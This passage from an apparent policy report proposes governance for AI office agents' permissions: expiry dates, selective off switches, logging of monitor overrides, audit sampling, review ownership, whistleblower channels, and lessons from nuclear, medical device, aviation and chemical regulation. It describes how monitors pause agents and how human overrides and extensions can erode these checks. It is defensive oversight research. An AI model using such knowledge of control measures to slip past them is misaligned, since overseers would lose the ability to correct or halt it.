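When a permission expires, the agent can go back to working as it did before the grant, for example by drafting emails and asking a person to send them. This would annoy customers less than losing the feature entirely, and they would have known the expiry date since launch. But the permission should still expire on that date if an appeal is pending, because otherwise the product team would benefit from every delay.

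The engineer on call should be able to suspend a permission without consulting either executive, but only the head of safety should be able to restore it. This also requires a working off switch. OpenAI's Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to 9 November 2026, stops a model's output at the level of the computers that run it. According to 日本時事新聞, it therefore works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into a particular program. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop producing output. An autonomy review would need a more selective switch that could turn off payments and leave the rest of the agent running, because an engineer may hesitate to stop an entire product over one suspicious transaction.

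The decision to restart a paused agent is easier to overlook. When OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses a session, OpenAI lets the user resume it if the alarm was false. That is sensible for a single task, since the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. But a user with a deadline has much the same incentives as a product manager. The record should therefore show how often people override the monitor, and the December reviewers should read those figures.

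Internal auditors can check the record by sampling. If employees make 500 changes to the agent's settings in a year and 10% of them are not recorded, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one unrecorded change (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The auditors should take the sample from the software's own history, because a sample taken from the record would include only recorded changes.

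This design would most likely fail through a blanket extension. In late December the chief executive might "temporarily" renew every grant because the review is late or a large customer has complained. Forbidding extensions altogether would be unrealistic, but the company could allow a single 30-day extension if the chief executive reports it to the risk committee and the grants expire when it ends.

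### Why an expiry date changes the burden of proof

Without an expiry date, a permission continues until someone shows that it is too dangerous. In the example, the analysts could show this for two of the twelve permissions. The other ten would stay, and expected harm would be 1.63 times the January level, above the cap. With an expiry date, a permission ends unless the product team shows that it deserves renewal, which the team could do for seven. With the same people and evidence, expected harm would be lower by 0.22 times the January level, entirely because the three permissions nobody is sure about would expire.

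Under the second rule, OpenAI's managers would have had to explain in April 2025 why the new GPT-4o was acceptable despite the testers' unease. OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule for training, with early guidelines that call for safety documentation before a run continues. These guidelines do not cover permissions, but they put the burden on the people who want to continue.

This burden is heavier for permissions that an agent rarely uses. If an agent has acted n times without a serious mistake, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 cases without a serious mistake. An agent that sends 50 unattended emails a week for each of 1,000 businesses could produce these within a week, while one that makes 20 large payments a month would need 125 years. For rare and serious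 actions, the product team will have to use tests and other arguments, or accept that a person must approve them.

The rule will also cause some harmless permissions to expire, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to outsiders. The company could reasonably renew by default any permission to edit drafts that anyone can restore, and let the head of safety object.

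### Product, safety or board

Product managers are a good choice to keep the record because they know what the agent does, which customers depend on it and where its logs are. If an unrecorded permission causes an incident, it is also clear who failed to record it. But they are a bad choice to make the decision, because they would be judging a year of their own work. Companies pay them to ship, so they could lose a bonus by judging that work harshly.

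A head of safety is more independent but may lack power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A safety owner who depends on the product side for data, computing power or engineers can be blocked even if nobody overrules their decisions. Expiry dates on approvals help because the product team then needs the safety owner to renew them.

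Boards have the formal power that safety staff lack, but they meet only a few times a year and depend on managers for information. These are serious handicaps for approving launches, which can happen weekly, but they matter less for a review held twice a year on known dates. Staff can also limit a board's power. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Few employees would resign over whether an AI office agent may send email, however, so a board that could not remove its chief executive might still refuse to renew that permission.

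For most developers, it is probably best for the product team to keep the record, the head of safety to make the decision, and the board to decide anything above the cap. The chief executive will still have great influence over all three, which is hard to avoid in a company. This is one reason to require written decisions, which auditors can read later.

### Does a legal duty strengthen the internal owner?

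Banks provide the best evidence, because regulators have pressed them for decades to appoint people who can restrain risk. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included the chief risk officer's seniority and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

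Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so these studies cannot prove that the officers made the difference. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), however, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin report that US banks took on more of the riskier kinds of derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They attribute this to other managers policing themselves less once somebody else was responsible for risk. Similarly, if a developer appointed a head of autonomy reviews with no power to refuse anything, product teams might grant permissions more freely because they expected the safety team to check them later.

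The findings are consistent if an officer's standing matters more than the title. A law could help by specifying that standing. US rules require the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. European data protection law forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job. Such rules still need enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

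The EU Code gives AI developers a similar structure, with one executive who owns the risk and another who monitors it. Signatories must also provide the people in these roles with enough staff, money and information. A safety owner who needs more engineers could cite this requirement, which is more persuasive than a general plea for caution.

A company can leave much of this open, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on complying with the Code and Californian law. The document makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code and that company's board responsible for oversight. For more detail, it refers readers to the SAG's role in the 2025 framework. It names no particular executive to own or monitor the risk.

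OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, and the company interprets the six-monthly report more narrowly than the Code's wording. It would skip a report if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, even if its affordances have, so an agent might gain twelve new permissions without a new report. OpenAI would still update the report if a model's use or its integration into the company's systems materially increased risk, but someone would have to add up the permissions to notice the increase. A legal duty gives whoever owns the review inside the company a stronger argument, but it can also put lawyers in charge of the question, and they may settle for what the law strictly requires.

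### Staff who object

Employees need a way to bypass the internal owner if the owner fails to act or is the problem. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

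OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about breaches of its framework and ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation. 日本時事新聞 reports that they can also nominate an incident for publication, and that the SAG settles disagreements about whether to publish it. These channels would be useful for reviewing autonomy, since the engineer who sees an agent misuse a permission may have no part in the review.

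Such channels work only if people trust them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July hack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the three wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including violations of its rules on handling information, but did not link the dismissals to the hack or to the employees' communication with METR. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three also feared that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, but the company denied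 that it would, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the dispute shows why a developer should tell its autonomy reviewers in writing what they may share and with whom. Reviewers handle logs, settings and incident reports, most of them confidential, and some reviewers will have to discuss them with outside assessors. Without written guidance, they may say too little out of caution or break a rule without knowing it.

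California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids developers from punishing them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

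The Californian rule would usually not protect an engineer who objects to giving an office agent yet another permission, because the likely harm, such as a wrong invoice, is not catastrophic. A developer could extend the protection by writing its autonomy review into its safety framework. Skipping the review would then break the law, and the rule would protect covered employees who reported it.

A developer can also reduce the need for whistleblowers. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If as many people could read the record of autonomy grants, someone who uses the agent every day would probably notice a permission missing from the record and could report it as an ordinary correction.

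## What other industries show about reviewing accumulated change

Regulators have dealt with long series of small changes to nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft for decades. The American nuclear and chemical industries have also tried policing themselves. Their experience shows how well reviews of accumulated change last, and whether making them compulsory helps.

| Scheme | What each review compares the product with | Who imposed it | Who can see a breach |
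|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-yearly safety review of nuclear plants | Current safety standards | National regulators, following international guidance | The regulator |
| US rule on changes to nuclear plants | The plant as already modified | The nuclear regulator | Inspectors, who check a sample of changes |
| US guidance on changes to medical devices | The last version the regulator cleared | The device regulator, under a law from 1976 | Inspectors who ask for the maker's records |
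| Changed product rule for aircraft | The certified design and relevant earlier changes | The aviation regulator | The regulator, and company engineers acting for it |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The industry's own standards of excellence | Plant owners, after an accident | Other members, their insurer and sometimes the regulator |
| Responsible Care, in its first decade | Targets each chemical company set for itself | A trade association | Almost nobody outside the company |

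### A nuclear review every ten years

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends a comprehensive safety review of every nuclear plant, typically every ten years. The agency's draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps that interval. It explains that within ten years, modifications may have combined to harm safety, equipment will have aged, and staff and standards will have changed. It adds that if reviewers wait much longer, they lose what they learned from the previous review.

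The operator first agrees with the regulator on the scope of the review and the standards to use. It then examines 14 "safety factors", from the condition of equipment to emergency planning, and combines the findings in a global assessment that covers their joint effects. Finally, it draws up a schedule of improvements. The process should take no more than three years, and routine reviews of individual modifications continue in the meantime.

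The guidance is not binding by itself, but EU law has required a review at least every ten years since 2014. The reviews can lead to expensive work. In February 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running 32 of the country's oldest reactors beyond their fourth review. The operator, EDF, had budgeted about €49 billion to refurbish its whole fleet between 2014 and 2025, although that also covered ordinary maintenance and changes after the Fukushima accident.

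The review resembles re-baselining, except that it compares a plant with today's standards rather than with the plant as it first opened. This works well in an industry whose standards have mostly become stricter. AI developers write many of their own standards and can loosen them, as Anthropic did with its researcher threshold. Reviewers therefore also need to compare AI agents with a fixed earlier version.

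### Why the United States does without it

The US regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59 in the eCFR) allows a nuclear plant's operator to make a change without prior approval unless it would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or fail one of several other tests. The operator applies the tests itself, keeps a written evaluation and reports its changes at least every two years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says this report is generally a few pages long.

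The operator has to measure each change against the plant's safety report, which counts as including the changes it has already made under the rule. The baseline therefore moves with every change. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed limits the resulting drift in one important case. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and a plant starts at 20. The first change may add 8, the second 7.2, and after n changes of the largest permitted size the estimate is

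100 − 80 × 0.9ⁿ

After twelve changes the dose is about 77, almost four times its starting value, and nobody outside the company has had to approve the increase. But changes made this way can never take the dose past the limit. An autonomy cap could use the same design, with the permitted size of each new grant shrinking as the total approaches the cap.

The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, gives the regulator's reasons for not requiring a review every ten years. The NRC's inspectors work at the plants every day, and the agency reviews each plant's performance every quarter. It can impose new requirements when a problem appears, without waiting for a review date. When an owner wants to run a plant beyond its first 40 years, the NRC also examines how the owner will manage the ageing of long-lived parts.

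An international mission concluded in 2010 that these processes sufficiently met the aims of a periodic review. NRC staff read a sample of summary reports from other countries' reviews and concluded in 2015 that the American system would have caught the same problems. The IAEA draft accepts such alternatives if they achieve the same results, and says they keep operators from facing a large backlog of improvements every ten years.

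These are good reasons, but in the 2015 exercise the NRC was judging its own system, and it relied on summaries. Licence renewal leaves out problems that also affect a plant's current operation, because the NRC deals with those as they arise. A periodic review also puts the burden on the operator, who has to explain where its plant falls short of current standards. In the United States, the burden is usually on the NRC, which must justify a new requirement for an existing reactor by showing that adequate protection depends on it, or that it would bring a substantial safety gain worth the cost.

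Nuclear licence renewal also resembles a feature sunset. By 2025, 97 reactors had received a first 20-year extension, and the NRC seems never to have refused one on safety grounds. The expiry date still has some effect, because applying forces an owner to plan for ageing. But few regulators would want to close a working power station only because its licence had expired, and a company would probably be just as reluctant to withdraw a permission that thousands of customers use every day.

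The Millstone plant in Connecticut drifted from its safety documents even under the earlier, stricter version of the rule. For years, operators at Unit 1 moved all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once during refuelling, sometimes sooner than those documents allowed. The rule was in force and inspectors were on site throughout, but it took the persistence of an employee, the engineer George Galatis, to expose the problem and get the NRC to act. By spring 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut, and Unit 1 never restarted. That October, the NRC asked every US operator to show that its plant still matched its design documents.

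The NRC later relaxed the regulation. According to the NRC, the revision that took effect in March 2001 let operators make changes that increased risk only minimally. The old wording did not allow even a minimal increase, a standard that was hard to apply to thousands of small modifications. A developer that required outside approval for every autonomy grant would probably face the same difficulty much sooner.

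### Medical devices and the last cleared version

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker must submit another if it changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* (2017), from the US Food and Drug Administration, says makers should compare each changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, and submit a new 510(k) when the changes together cross that threshold, even if no single change does.

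This catches accumulation better than the nuclear rule does. With a threshold of 10%, the company with twelve grants would have to submit after every second one. But each clearance also sets a new baseline. If the FDA cleared all six submissions, expected harm would still rise by 80% over the year, although this time outsiders would have reviewed the increases along the way.

There is evidence of such drift in the case of DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant the company recalled in 2010. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) found that its clearance rested, directly or indirectly, on 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The chain ran through different products, but the mechanism was the same, because each device needed to be compared only with its immediate predecessors.

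High-risk medical devices go through a stricter process that requires clinical evidence, and makers then file supplements for later changes. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices approved between 1979 and 2012, with a median of 50 supplements per device. More than a third of the supplements changed the design. Most changes were probably improvements, but after so many, the first review may have covered little of a device's final form.

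The rule also depends on the maker's own judgement. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument for examining the upper gut, after deciding that the redesign needed no new clearance, but the FDA later disagreed. By the time the FDA cleared a modified version in January 2016, closed-channel duodenoscopes from Olympus and two other makers had infected at least 250 patients worldwide, according to a Senate staff report that month. The instruments were hard to clean, so bacteria passed between patients. An FDA investigator can ask for a maker's records of changes, but hospitals and competitors normally can't.

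Tightening the rule proved politically difficult. When the FDA proposed new guidance in 2011, manufacturers said it would increase submissions exponentially, according to the law firm Sidley (2017), and the National Law Review describes the reaction as an "uproar". Congress had the draft withdrawn the next year. Manufacturers therefore kept using the 1997 guidance until the FDA replaced it in 2017 with a version that the agency said was not intended to change policy significantly. Companies pay a fee for each submission, $24,335 in the 2025 fiscal year, but testing and delay usually matter more. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for answers.

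An AI developer could compare each new version with the last cleared one however quickly it releases them, because changes, rather than dates, trigger the comparison. But nobody clears AI agents, so the developer would have to choose the baseline version itself and could choose a permissive one.

### Approving changes in advance

Frequent submissions suit AI devices poorly because their makers want to retrain them on new data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes future modifications. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan also explains how the maker will develop and test each modification, and assesses the modifications' risks and benefits, including their combined effect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without another submission,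 provided the tests succeed.

The cumulative effect is then judged before the changes are made, as it can be for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. A developer could submit the permissions it plans to give an office agent over a year, with a test for each and a limit on the total, so product teams would know what they could release.

The law also guards against one kind of drift, in which a maker builds on changes to a rival's device that the FDA never saw in finished form. Another maker claiming that its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not the version after the planned changes.

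The plans must keep a device within its intended use, so a maker can plan to retrain software that detects a tumour but cannot plan for it to start prescribing drugs. An office agent that begins to spend money seems closer to the second case. Advance plans may work better for extending an agent's existing permission, for example to more customers or slightly larger payments, than for granting a new kind of permission.

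### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new design. It can then change the design for decades by amending the certificate. Under the FAA's changed product rule, a changed aircraft must in principle meet the latest safety requirements. The manufacturer may follow older ones if the change is not significant or does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little to safety. When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all relevant earlier changes.

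The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate, although the aircraft had much larger engines. Those engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added the MCAS flight-control software to compensate. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two MAX 8 crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

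The rule's cumulative test did not prevent this. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, recommended that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. By that standard, they should have judged the MAX more as a complete aircraft and less as a list of differences from its predecessor. The argument for re-baselining is similar.

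Boeing also had strong commercial reasons to make the changes look small. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had obtained an exception from modern requirements for crew alerts after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work, so the people best placed to notice that a small change had become a large one worked for the company that wanted it to stay small. In a settlement in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

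Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that act without a pilot's input, and the FAA must review novel features before delegating their approval. The Act required the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule with its foreign counterparts. It also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were still uncertified when that deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the fleet.

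Mandatory oversight therefore failed once because the regulator had too little information, and was later relaxed because a large manufacturer had missed a deadline. It still did more than a voluntary promise could have, because regulators could ground the aircraft whether or not Boeing agreed. In the United States, the grounding lasted about 20 months. No authority has an equally routine way to take an AI agent out of service, and most errors by office agents are too scattered to attract the attention that two crashes did.

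### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced US nuclear companies that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that evaluates its members' plants. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

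INPO teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years. They compare it with standards that go beyond the legal minimum and give it an overall score. Between visits, INPO analysts study performance data for early signs of decline. If a member company is unresponsive, INPO's chief executive contacts it and can then go to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend its membership.

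INPO's evaluations also put financial pressure on its members. INPO passes the results to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and they affect what members pay for cover. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Divided equally among the 94 operating US reactors, that would be about $1.2 million each. A large reactor that sold 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $30 each would earn $240 million, so its share would be about half a percent of revenue. Companies also lend staff to INPO, and expected to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

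INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, and the public sees very little of them. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC may also watch some evaluations if the company agrees.

In its contribution to the NRC report, INPO says US plants are performing at record levels. According to the NRC, workers' average collective radiation dose per reactor has fallen by more than 90% since its peak in 1980. But the NRC also tightened its own rules over that period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, however, and INPO calls its goal of halving equipment failures and other serious events from the 2021 level "challenging".

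### Chemical companies trusting one another

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted such codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves, and says that this description could soon fit AI. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, with no third-party check required. As early as 1994, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* identified collective action problems in the scheme.

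*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US law had required factories to file since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.

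Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have been a smoke screen that protected poor performers from public pressure. The association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

The researchers were cautious about the finding that members did worse. When a second analysis compared each company with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but that analysis could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, possibly because the programme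 drew attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

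The difference fits the two-developer model, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while ordinary emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A voluntary scheme for AI might likewise work better for agents a company uses internally than for those it sells to customers.

The programme became stricter after the first study. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Basta, a trade-press writer, later called the evolution of the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable", given that it may have begun as a defensive move. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes usually need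 both impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

INPO had such pressure from the beginning. King and Lenox note that it twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered one of the two plants to shut down. They repeat a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". There were also fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. AI developers are also few, but they lack that protection. An autonomy pact with inspections like INPO's but no regulator behind it might therefore hold for a while, then weaken when one member had a popular feature to defend.

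### Speed and measurement

Auto mode went from preview to default in about five months. At that pace, 24 such changes could occur in the ten years between two nuclear reviews. A developer could review more often, but Anthropic's hurried three-month tests showed that the interval can only be shortened so far. The device rule suggests instead making a quick comparison after every change and starting a full review only when the accumulated change crosses a threshold.

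A review of accumulated change requires a measure of the total. Nuclear operators can estimate radiation doses, and King and Lenox could count pounds of chemicals because the law required companies to publish the amounts. They write that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be impossible for AI agents today because developers do not have to publish what their agents may do without approval.

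The measure need not be perfect. King and Lenox took their toxicity weights from federal thresholds for reporting spills, under which a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with another federal scale and 0.13 with a university's scale, yet switching to the university's scale did not change their findings. Developers could start with rough weights for the autonomy index described earlier, publish the underlying counts, and let outsiders test whether other weights would change the result.
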